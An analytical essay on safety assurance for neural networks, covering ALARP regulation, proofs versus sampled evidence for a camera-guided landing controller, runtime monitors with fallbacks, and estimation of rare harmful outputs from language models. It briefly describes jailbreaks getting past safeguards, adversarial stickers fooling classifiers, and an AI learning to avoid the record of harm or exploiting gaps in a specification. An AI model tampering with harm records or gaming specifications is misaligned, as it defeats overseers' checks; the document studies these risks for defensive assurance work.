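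Another objection is that the people who bear a risk may get nothing in return. HSE accepts this too, giving the example of a dam that endangers the people nearby while others further away share the benefits. ALARP partly allows for this through the stricter limit for the public and the higher disproportion factor for serious public risks, but neither compensates someone who lives under the approach path and never flies. HSE says society should settle such questions through public discussion, representative institutions and the courts, so an engineer's calculation can inform the decision but can't make it legitimate.

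Critics also doubt the numbers. In its 1988 report, HSE estimated the yearly chance of a large uncontrolled release from a reactor at about one in a million, but allowed for up to 1 in 100,000 because it could not quantify some causes, such as human error. Defenders of ALARP reply that most decisions don't depend on such figures, since an operator normally shows compliance by following established good practice. This is a good reply for a pressure vessel, but it is weak for a neural network because there is much less established practice to follow. In novel cases, ONR treats good practice as only a starting point and expects a more detailed argument. Decisions about neural networks are therefore likely to depend more on the failure probability, even though it is least reliable there. An official can reduce that dependence by favouring safeguards that work whatever the network does, such as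 a fence or a monitor with its own sensors.

Finally, an operator might use cost as an excuse to omit safeguards. ONR's guide has several rules against this:

- A cost-benefit analysis is never enough on its own, and it cannot justify an intolerable risk or poor engineering.
- The operator's inability to afford a safeguard is irrelevant.
- If installing the safeguard extends a planned shutdown, only the extension counts as a cost.

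Others complain that ALARP is too strict. NEI Magazine quotes British critics who say that it sometimes works as a "ratchet", requiring ever lower risks for negligible benefit. In November 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* proposed replacing the gross disproportion test with a test of what is proportionate. According to Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, the proposal follows a judge's remark that the gross disproportion test was an "unjustified gloss" on the statute. If "proportionate" meant that costs could not exceed benefits, then, based on the best estimate, the most the operator in the example would have to spend would fall from £339,600 to £113,200.

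Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* reports that the government has chosen instead to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) cites an assessment that some of the promised clarifications, including definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late by the end of September.

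### A coverage statement where a proof was practicable

ALARP allows statistical evidence. HSE and ONR both use failure probabilities, and neither requires a mathematical proof of safety. But the duty is to reduce the risk, and a coverage statement only measures it. Even an accurate statement that a robot arm hits someone once in ten million hours doesn't show that the arm is as safe as the operator could reasonably have made it.

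ONR expects operators to start with the safest option and choose the safest that is reasonably practicable. For the robot arm, one option is the SARA shield, which checks each movement and reduced the arm's movement by about 7% in experiments by Thumm and colleagues. An operator who relied on sampling instead would have to show that this reduction, together with the cost of the shield and its sensors, was grossly disproportionate to the injuries the shield would prevent. That would usually be difficult if people worked beside the arm every day.

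The corridor network is different because no existing tool can prove that a camera-fed controller will keep an aircraft in its corridor through 1,200 commands, so a developer can't be faulted for omitting that proof. When a full measure is impracticable, ONR expects developers to consider partial ones, and an independent monitor is the obvious candidate.

A proof also counts in this comparison only if it reduces the risk. Proving that an unchanged controller is safe prevents no accidents, although it may remove a great deal of doubt. Under ALARP, that doubt counts only through the cautious estimate of risk. A proof could therefore be worth its cost if engineers use a loose upper bound on the risk, but might appear worthless if they use the best estimate.

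### A failure probability fixed in advance

Levy and Perl want a public authority to set the acceptable failure probability before any testing, and they call for public deliberation before the authority sets it. They compare this probability to a speed limit, which implicitly accepts some deaths in exchange for mobility.

The proposal differs from ALARP because a system that passes its test needs no further improvement, even if that improvement would be cheap. The two could work together if the fixed probability set the upper limit of tolerable risk and ALARP still required reasonably practicable reductions below it.

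Levy and Perl illustrate their test with a car's emergency braking network and a limit of one failure in a billion hours. They divide that allowance among conditions such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. The probability that the network fails in a condition, multiplied by how often the condition occurs, gives the share of the allowance that condition uses. The same calculation can be done for the corridor, where low sun over a wet runway occurs on one approach in 20,000. If the network always fails in that condition, and there is one approach per flight hour, that condition alone uses 50,000 times the allowance.

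To measure the failure probability, the developer takes a picture that the network classifies correctly, makes many slightly altered copies, and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. If these scores follow a normal distribution, possibly after a transformation, the fitted curve gives the probability that the network's confidence in a wrong answer will exceed a set level. The developer repeats this for many pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

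The fitted curve lets the developer estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in the sample, but it is also the method's main weakness. On a normal curve, a one-in-a-billion event lies six standard deviations from the mean, and a sample of 1,000 rarely contains anything beyond four. Suppose one alteration in 10,000 makes the network fail badly. A sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no such alteration. The scores could then pass the normality check, and the developer could estimate a failure probability of one in a billion, which is 100,000 times too low. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

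The method's reported estimates agree closely with exact calculations, but not nearly closely enough for this use. In one test on text with typing errors, the estimate was 94.44% and the true value was 94.61%. The gap of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times the braking network's whole allowance. The scores in such text tests also often fail the normality check. The developer must then either find a narrower range of conditions in which the scores pass or count every case, which is impractical for large networks. If neither works, the method can't give a valid certificate. Narrowing the range also risks certifying the network for conditions in which the scores pass rather than those the car will meet.

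The braking example was not run on a real system and includes no sample size. Levy and Perl say a developer can calculate one in advance from Hoeffding's inequality. At their 99% confidence, keeping the margin below one in a billion takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures, or 73,000 years at a million pictures a second. Counting failures directly would take 4.6 billion independent trials with no failures, which is 500 million times fewer but still a very large test.

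An authority could adopt only the first half of the proposal. It could publish the limit and the operating conditions, then require developers to count failures on complete runs, which doesn't depend on a normal curve. That would work for failure probabilities down to about one in 100,000, the lowest that sampling alone can support.

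## When to require a worst-case proof instead

Sampled runs alone can support a claimed failure rate of about one in 100,000, but a pilotless landing approach needs one in a billion, so an official could ask for a worst-case proof. Aviation authorities don't appear to require such proofs for learned controllers. However, EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* looked at mathematical proof methods as part of learning assurance, and EASA has since described them as an efficient way to meet certification objectives.

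### What a coverage statement leaves out

The corridor claim allows the aircraft to leave the corridor on one approach in a thousand, whether it drifts out by a metre or dives into a hillside, so every allowed exit could be a catastrophe. Counting dives separately would not help, because 13,809 approaches without a dive support the same limit of one in a thousand. Liu and colleagues' estimates have a geometric version of this problem, because they could miss the thin region.

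Attackers look for the failures that random sampling misses. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car, and a network misclassified it as a speed limit sign in 85% of the frames. Suppose some pattern of paint beside a runway would steer the corridor network off course, but occurs by chance on only one approach in ten million. The developer's test would almost certainly miss it, but once somebody paints the pattern, every approach to that runway could fail.

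Feedback causes a different problem. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that when a controller learns by copying an expert, its total error can grow with the square of the length of the run. Over 1,200 commands, the total could be 1,200 times the sum of the errors on single commands. The corridor claim already accounts for this by counting complete approaches, but the approval itself can cause a slower kind of feedback. If an airline responds to it by scheduling more landings at dusk, the distribution on which the claim depends changes.

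Every aircraft in a fleet also shares the same design faults. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI for mission-critical engineering, cites work by Liu and Ma on digital controls in nuclear plants, where the shared cause of failure that most concerns engineers is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs.

Suppose 100 corridor aircraft land on the same evening. If each leaves the corridor independently on one approach in a thousand, two or more will leave on about one evening in 215. If the only cause is a haze that makes the network fail on one evening in a thousand, all 100 will leave on that evening. Both cases average one exit every ten evenings, so the coverage figure is the same.

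These arguments support better sampling plans as much as they support proofs, since a developer can hire attackers, fly whole approaches and test shared conditions. But no sampling plan overcomes Butler and Finelli's objection that nobody can test for a failure rate of one in a billion hours.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers every behaviour of a model, but the model may be wrong. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes one way to construct such a proof. Engineers train a second neural network on sampled behaviour to act as a certificate, a function whose properties would establish safety. A solver then searches the whole model for a state where those properties fail, which requires full knowledge of the model. For the corridor, engineers know the network's weights and have good equations for the aircraft, but no such knowledge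 of the camera's view.

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, identify the same gap, that nobody knows the exact relationship between a system's true state and how it looks. Nobody can write a formal specification of "sees the runway" either. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, in *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022), suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead. This partly works for the corridor, because "the aircraft stays inside" refers only to positions. But the proof still needs a list of the images that could appear at each position, so somebody has to decide what a runway can look like in rain, under snow or with new markings.

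*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) makes that decision easier to inspect. Its image generator, which stands in for the camera, takes physical conditions such as lighting as inputs, so an official can see what range of conditions the proof covers. But Akinwande and colleagues trained the generator on simulated pictures and, like Cai and colleagues, can't guarantee that it matches the real world. A proof, like a simulation, will miss any condition nobody modelled, such as a smear on the lens.

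A proof also establishes only the property that somebody specified, which may be less than an official might assume from the words "formally verified". In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained and certified a controller for a simulated drone with ten state variables in 644 seconds on a desktop computer. They proved that flight paths within a large region converge, under certain conditions. They did not prove that the drone stays in the region, and some simulated flights left it before the controller brought them back. They also left the limits that real motors impose on control inputs for future work.

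Because proof tools overestimate which states a system can reach, a developer who relies on them may have to reject safe controllers. In an emergency-braking test, Cai and colleagues divided a car's possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and could not determine whether 3,868 of them were safe. Akinwande and colleagues later proved 3,867 of those cells safe for every image the generator could produce and found the other one unsafe. An official who treated unresolved cells as unsafe would have rejected nearly 40% of all the cells to exclude that one.

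### How far proofs now reach

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER, the tool described in *Closing the Loop*, on standard problems in which the controller receives the exact state instead of a picture:

| System | State variables | Hidden layers of the controller | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating body | 6 | 3 of 64 neurons | 30 | Proved in 3.5 seconds |
| Wheeled vehicle | 4 | 1 of 500 | 50 | Proved in 79 seconds |
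| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 2 of 64 | 30 | Proved in 14 minutes |
| Aeroplane | 12 | 100, 100 and 20 | 20 | Reachable set found in 15 seconds, but the requirement is false |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | 40 | Inconclusive |
| Drone | 12 | 3 of 64 | 50 | Inconclusive |

None of the compared tools could settle the last two. Docking has only four state variables, so the number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty. The size of the starting set probably matters. The wheeled vehicle starts in a square 0.05 units across, while the spacecraft may start anywhere in a square 36 units across. The corridor aircraft can start anywhere across the corridor's wide end, and it runs for 1,200 steps, 24 times as many as the longest run in the table.

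Proofs take far more computation when the system uses a camera. The braking problem has only two state variables, but settling all 10,000 cells with greyscale images took 1,043 GPU-hours (hours of work on one graphics processor). Much of the improvement came from also working backwards from the collision. The tool finds every state from which the car might hit the obstacle, then checks that the car can't reach any of them. This step settled 3,774 of the 6,536 safe cells. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) had earlier combined this backward approach with the usual forward calculation.

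With colour images, Akinwande and colleagues settled 82% of the cells in 550 GPU-hours. They estimate the whole problem would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. Dividing the corridor's twelve state variables as finely as the car's two would produce 10²⁴ cells.

Requiring proofs could also push developers towards less accurate vision networks. In about ten GPU-hours, researchers verified 120 cells with a small convolutional network but only 10 with a larger one that uses attention, which proof tools handle poorly. The larger network's average distance error was 17 centimetres, compared with 38 for the smaller one.

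Ma and colleagues offer a compromise that combines reachability analysis and an image generator with statistical bounds. They tested it on landings in a flight simulator. The guarantee is partly probabilistic, so it can't replace evidence about rare visual conditions.

### Monitor, switch and fallback

Runtime assurance requires no proof about the network. *GURU* traces the idea to Sha's Simplex architecture of 2001, in which a complex controller operates only under the supervision of a simpler, verified one. ASTM International's standard F3269 applies it to unmanned aircraft. According to ASTM (2021), a safety monitor checks whether the complex function is working correctly or driving the aircraft towards an unsafe state. If the monitor detects a problem, it disengages that function and starts a recovery function.

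Wang and colleagues give the conditions for this to work. The system must start in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe indefinitely. The monitor must block every command that fails its check, and the fallback's own commands must always pass. Engineers can prove these properties without modelling the network.

The corridor monitor suggested earlier could take position and heading from satellite and inertial navigation, and the fallback could turn the aircraft back towards the centreline as it climbs. The monitor has to switch to the fallback early enough to keep the aircraft inside the corridor. If the aircraft is flying at 90 knots, 15 degrees off the correct heading, and takes two seconds to detect the problem and roll into a 20-degree bank, it will move about 44 metres closer to the edge before the turn stops its drift. At 5 degrees, it will move about 10 metres. Near the runway,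 where the corridor is narrow, the monitor would have to intervene at much smaller heading errors.

Abrupt switching can make the aircraft move erratically if the network keeps steering towards the edge. Wang and colleagues describe a smoother alternative, the control barrier function, which changes each command only as much as safety requires. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports on their use on the VISTA F-16, an experimental jet.

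In this arrangement, a coverage statement still helps predict how often the monitor will intervene. In the earlier fleet, which flies 100,000 approaches a year, the monitor would turn up to about 100 exits into climbs, along with some approaches that would have recovered without help. Levy and Perl similarly propose using their certified failure bound as a baseline for a monitor that would start a "minimum risk manoeuvre" if conditions moved outside those the certificate covers.

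### EASA and Daedalean's objections

Cima and colleagues, writing for EASA and Daedalean, accept a monitor and fallback as a valid solution in some cases, but reject the arrangement as a general substitute for evidence about the complex function. One reason is that a safe fallback may be the hardest part to design. A taxiing aircraft can brake, but stopping on a runway may put it in the path of another aircraft. The corridor aircraft can climb away, but that only postpones the landing, and a pilotless aircraft whose network keeps failing will eventually run out of fuel.

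They also argue that the monitor may need to be as complex as the function it supervises. In that case, they think developers would probably get a more reliable system by putting the complexity into the function itself. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel describe such a monitor in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*. It brakes a taxiing aircraft if the crew ignores a "do not enter" sign, and it needs a neural network to recognise the sign. Whether the objection applies to the corridor depends on the hazard. A simple program can compare a satellite position with the corridor's edges, but detecting another aircraft on the runway takes a system that can recognise one.

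*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) explores using the network's own uncertainty as a monitor during landing, which might be simpler. But these uncertainty estimates can fail on unfamiliar runways, where the monitor matters most, as happened with Daedalean's overconfident network.

Cima and colleagues also warn that the monitor, switch and controller can interact in unexpected ways and make the whole system less safe. They think similar arrangements failed in the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Even a perfect monitor would not make the network do its job. They advise against letting a network move an aircraft's control surfaces directly from camera images, as the corridor network does. They would limit the network to interpreting single images and leave the rest to conventional software.

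This criticism concerns the 2017 edition of F3269, and a revision appeared in November 2021. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who included engineers from the FAA and Boeing, explained the reasons for it. ASTM presents the revised standard as an alternative to design-stage assurance for functions that are hard to certify. Under it, developers derive requirements for the whole arrangement and verify them by accepted engineering methods. That partly addresses the concern about interactions, but it doesn't make a complex monitor simpler.

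Experience with human pilots also provides some support. An appendix to the 2017 standard treats the pilot as the complex function and adds a system that prevents flight into terrain. The US Air Force has used such a system on F-16s since 2014 and credits it with saving pilots' lives. Preventing flight into terrain is easier than monitoring a landing, because the system can compare the flight path with a terrain map and pull up.

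No civil authority appears to have published a rule that accepts weaker evidence for a neural network because a monitor supervises it. ASTM intended the 2017 edition as a means of compliance, but EASA did not recognise it as one. Cima and colleagues left the question of credit to future work. An FAA engineer contributed to the paper, but that does not mean the FAA approved it.

In ordinary aviation practice, ARP4754A can allow level A for one function and level C for another if the two are independent and a catastrophe requires both to fail. A developer might therefore propose a level A monitor and a level C network. The authority would have to agree that the two are independent and that the monitor and fallback can prevent the catastrophe without the network.

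### Choosing what to require

The first consideration is the severity of the hazard. If a failure rate of one in 100,000 approaches or higher is acceptable, a coverage statement may be enough. The developer needs another kind of evidence for a stricter target.

An official may also have reason to ask for a proof when the target is looser. If an exit leads only to a second attempt at landing, the operator can count exits in service and correct the fault, but nobody can reverse a fatal crash. The danger is greater in a large fleet of identical aircraft, because many could fail before anyone corrects the fault. A proof is also more valuable if an attacker can change what the camera captures, provided the model includes those changes.

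What the official can reasonably demand then depends on whether a proof is feasible and whether a safe fallback exists:

| | Safe fallback available | No safe fallback |
|---|---|---|
| **Proof of the whole loop feasible** | Require that proof, or a proof of the monitor and fallback | Require a proof of the whole loop |
| **Proof of the whole loop not feasible** | Require a proof of the monitor and fallback, and a coverage statement for the network | Restrict the use until the risk is tolerable, or refuse approval |

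A robot arm that can stop safely has a fallback, and engineers can already prove each of its movements safe. For the corridor, if the aircraft is high enough to climb away and has another way to land, the official can ask for a proof of the monitor and the climb. A pilotless aircraft that relies only on the camera network may have no safe fallback in the last seconds before touchdown, and no current tool can prove the network safe. The official should refuse that use until the developer adds an independent way to land, such as radio guidance.

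## Whether guarantees for frontier AI must be probabilistic

The corridor network has one task, and anyone can tell when it has failed, but a frontier model may write code in one session and run other programs for hours in the next, so nobody can draw its reachable set as a tube through the air. Most frontier models are large language models, networks that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each token at random according to probabilities they calculate. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could prove such a system safe or every guarantee will have to allow for some failures.

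### Proofs, bounds and cautious theories

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. No system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. A simple program can check a proof that a far more capable one found, so people would not have to trust the AI that wrote it.

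Under Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, powerful hardware would run only "proof-carrying code", software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a stated specification. They apply this to a scenario from the Center for AI Safety in which a terrorist group uses AI to make and spread a virus. Biochemical design software would output only designs that are provably safe for people, and neither DNA synthesisers nor the drones meant to release the virus would run without a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the deployed code will not be neural networks, which look too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and other tools would turn these into ordinary code.

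*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) accepts a wider range of guarantees. Its approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which checks the system against both. The verifier may produce a proof, a bound on the probability of violating the specification, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as computing time grows. The paper grades verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1 and a sound bound on the failure probability at level 9. A proof that failure is impossible is also at level 9, because it sets the bound at zero. The corridor claim is below level 9 because its limit holds only with a stated confidence.

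Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose calculating a bound before each action. Their guardrail holds many theories of how the world works and uses Bayes' rule to weight them by how well they fit the data. It then takes the most alarming prediction made by any theory that is still plausible. With probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm under the true theory) ≤ max over i in I of P(harm under theory i)

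A theory belongs to the set I if it has at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and every more probable theory. For the guarantee to hold, α must be smaller than δ times the true theory's initial weight. If that weight was one in a million and the developer wants 99% assurance (δ = 0.01), α must be below 10⁻⁸. The guardrail must then consider extremely improbable theories, and one of them may predict disaster from a harmless action.

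Bengio and colleagues saw this problem in a simulation where an agent chose among ten actions that could cause an explosion. With α close to zero, the guardrail prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action. With intermediate values of α, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions. The limit on harm applied to each action separately. An agent that took a 10% risk 25 times would have a 93% chance of causing an explosion, so a developer would need another limit for whole runs.

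### Proofs about symbols and proofs about machines

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that guarantees from formal verification do not carry over to the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally verified software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing. Dickson cites figures suggesting that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the failure risk. Eliminating every software fault would therefore have cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

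Dickson thinks that proving the virus in the example harmless would require simulating it in a human body over several years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that biologists don't know what much of human RNA does. Even with a correct proof, the buyer of a DNA synthesiser wouldn't know whether their machine matched the one in the proof, down to the wiring.

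A commenter on Dickson's essay said that Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed something narrower, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That goal is much more realistic and requires a list of forbidden sequences instead of a simulated body, but the synthesiser would still make any dangerous sequence missing from the list. Omohundro, also replying to the essay, agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but expected more powerful adversaries and AI that is better at mathematics to make formal methods both necessary and practical.

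Dickson's criticism works well against the claim that every machine in the virus example could carry a proof of safety. It is weaker against Dalrymple and colleagues, who accept probability bounds and say that a world model should include its own uncertainty.

### Testing the case for probability

The argument that guarantees must be probabilistic rests on three premises: nobody can write a complete specification of safety, nobody can be certain that their model of the world is correct, and frontier models work in open environments. All three are largely true, but they have different consequences.

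If a specification leaves something out, a proof can be certain but cover less than people wanted. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, the code that prevented unauthorised launches of American nuclear missiles was "00000000" for 15 years. A proof that no missile could launch without the code would have been valid throughout. Sampling has the same weakness, because people have to define failure before they can count failures. An incomplete specification is therefore no reason to prefer a probability to a proof.

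Bengio and colleagues describe a particularly difficult version of this problem, in which two theories about a variable make identical predictions as long as harm is recorded correctly. One theory is that the variable shows when harm occurs, and the other is that it shows when someone records harm. More data collected under those conditions cannot show which theory is correct, so an AI might learn to avoid the record of harm instead of the harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest counting tampering with the record as a harm in itself.

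Uncertainty about the world model does lead to a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues give the calculation for a proof that covers n steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the proved property should hold in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in a million, a proof about the corridor's 1,200 commands would support a 99.88% chance of success. Over a million steps, which a busy software agent could reach, the figure would fall to 37%. No verifier can supply ε, because ε describes the gap between the model and the world. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to research on learned models whose abstraction error can be measured. Those measurements could provide part of ε, if the error stays the same in new conditions.

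A developer can also make the guarantee conditional instead of probabilistic. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people as free to do anything within a defined set of actions, and requiring the proof to hold for every action in the set. The robot arm's shield relies on a condition of this kind, that no body part approaches faster than 1.6 metres a second. The result is certain as long as people stay within the set, but somebody still has to judge how often they will go outside it.

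Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This doesn't quite follow, because the AI needs a model good enough for only one plan to work, while a verifier needs one that covers every plan the AI might try.

Proof suits an open environment better than sampling does, because a coverage statement based on samples needs a stable distribution of inputs and a worst-case proof doesn't. For example, a proof that a program rejects every login without valid credentials also covers unknown attackers. Together, the premises rule out certainty about a frontier model's safety in the world, but they give no reason to think that sampled runs can establish how likely the model is to be safe.

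*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a more sweeping objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that a proof based on current physics might stop holding when physicists revise their theories. This is a minor worry compared with an incomplete specification or a loose cable. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that existing theories are accurate in known domains, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those domains.

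### What cheap proofs change

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro cited a system that had proved 82.6% of the theorems in one library of known results. AI systems have since produced machine-checked proofs of famous open problems. Proving that software meets its specification once took human experts an enormous effort, as with the seL4 operating-system kernel, but AI systems can now do that work.

A program can be proven to meet its specification and still be wrong if the specification leaves something out. Suppose a developer asks an AI for a program that sorts a list, along with a proof that the output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list would qualify, because the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. Omissions are harder to spot in a specification for a power grid, and an AI that searches hard for the easiest provable program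 is likely to find them. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of writing specifications, with help from AI. Dickson likewise expected AI to help more with proving than with modelling or specifying.

The largest public test of these ideas, the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has changed direction for related reasons. Its original plan, from 2024, was to show that AI could run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that it had abandoned plans to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the work because frontier models were improving so quickly that they would probably gain most of the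 necessary abilities anyway.

*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, reports that £18 million moved from that work to tools for modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure. Such a firewall is valuable and achievable, but it protects systems that an AI might attack and provides no guarantee about the AI itself.

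Ammann expects that as proving scales up, people will have to place their trust mainly in the specifications and assumptions, so the programme is also developing ways for people to examine them. Its specifications can include probabilities, such as a limit on the chance of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. Ammann also lists Dickson's question about the machine on the bench as an open problem, since anyone relying on a proof needs reason to believe it describes the system in front of them.

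Another difficulty is that some steps in proofs about language models depend on judgements that no one can prove. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes certificates for systems built around language models, but every certificate is conditional on machine-learned or human judgements. A certificate that answers stay consistent when questions are reworded can be correct but misleading if the component that rewords them does so badly. The certificates still let an auditor find and reproduce the step that went wrong.

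### Estimating failures too rare to see

If developers can't prove that a model never does something, they can try to estimate how often it does. Ordinary testing gives a poor idea of this. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models. They recorded each model's single most likely answer, then sampled 10,000 answers to each request:

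| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes matter at these rates. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of the requests that never produced a harmful answer would still appear in the last column.

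Angell and colleagues avoid sampling so many answers by using importance sampling, which the corridor developer could also use for rare gusts. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 are enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. They also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

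Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) tried to estimate much smaller probabilities, between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The models were small, with one, two or four layers. Each rare event was a single token that the model would hardly ever choose. Each method could run the model 65,536 times. Wu and Hilton compared the estimates with counts from 4.3 billion random inputs, but even these counts are imprecise for the rarest tokens, since a one-in-a-billion event would occur only about four times.

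Importance sampling worked best, but it has to find inputs that cause the failure. The alternative is to study the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolate. One method splits each of n recorded activity patterns into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them into n² artificial patterns. This was less accurate, but Wu and Hilton remain interested in it because it could work when no search would find an input that causes the failure. They acknowledge that the failures people worry about involve long outputs or actions in the world rather than a single token.

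Parulekar and Liu (2026) continued this work on similarly small models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They applied splitting, the method that copies simulated flights as they drift towards the corridor's edge, to a model's internal activity. Splitting often scored better than the earlier extrapolation method when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the older method could score better because it tended to overestimate, which is the error a safety engineer would usually prefer.

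In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability p that each test query would produce a dangerous answer from full-sized Claude models, and gave the query a score of −ln(−ln p). Near the top of the range, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to predict the score of the most dangerous query in a much larger set.

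Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to estimate the risk among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation. But a factor of ten in either direction is a hundredfold range, as wide as the step between two of the FAA's severity classes. The largest tests covered three orders of magnitude, and extending the line to billions of queries assumes that it stays straight.

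All these results are estimates, which can be too low. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate a lower bound on the probability of harm that is certain, given a fixed prompt and a classifier that defines harm. They treat all possible answers as a tree that branches at each token, search for harmful branches and add up their probabilities. The true probability cannot be lower than this sum, so the bound can prove that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. Their upper bounds still come from sampling and hold with a stated confidence.

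The same tree could give a guaranteed upper bound, because the probability of harm is at most one minus the total probability of the answers known to be harmless. To show that harm occurs less than once in a million answers, a developer would have to find harmless answers that make up more than 99.9999% of the probability. With 50,000 possible tokens and answers of 100 tokens, the number of possible answers has 470 digits, so the method is practical only when a few answers account for nearly all the probability.

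Language models can go through far more trials than aircraft. Demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion takes 3 billion clean trials, which is more than aircraft can fly. ChatGPT would handle that many prompts in a day and a half, based on the figure of 2 billion a day that Angell and colleagues cite. At that volume, one failure in a billion still means two harmful answers a day. Recognising the failures and knowing whether next week's prompts will resemble this week's are harder problems than collecting enough trials.

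### Users who attack and models that notice tests

A statistical guarantee can cover hostile users as long as their behaviour doesn't change. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives a certificate for data made up of jailbreak attempts, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The certificate holds only while the model, its settings and the distribution of prompts stay the same.

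Attackers deliberately change that distribution. Like the pattern of paint beside the runway, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards may be very rare until somebody posts it online. Dalrymple and colleagues note that users got around ChatGPT's precautions within a day of release, although OpenAI had evaluated the model for months. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt.

Even ordinary changes can break a guarantee. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports that when researchers calibrated a system on one data set and used it on another where errors were more common than the target allowed, the error rate exceeded the certified limit in 14 of 16 cases. A monitor that received the correct result for every output wrongly certified none of these cases, but most uses of a frontier model provide no such feedback.

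Agents that carry out long tasks cause another problem, because each step depends on earlier ones. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that this dependence violates the independence that standard bounds require, and that developers must re-estimate the probabilities whenever they replace the model. Counting whole runs, as in the corridor, solves the first problem if the runs are independent of each other. The second resembles the problem with the robot camera, whose count restarted with each retraining.

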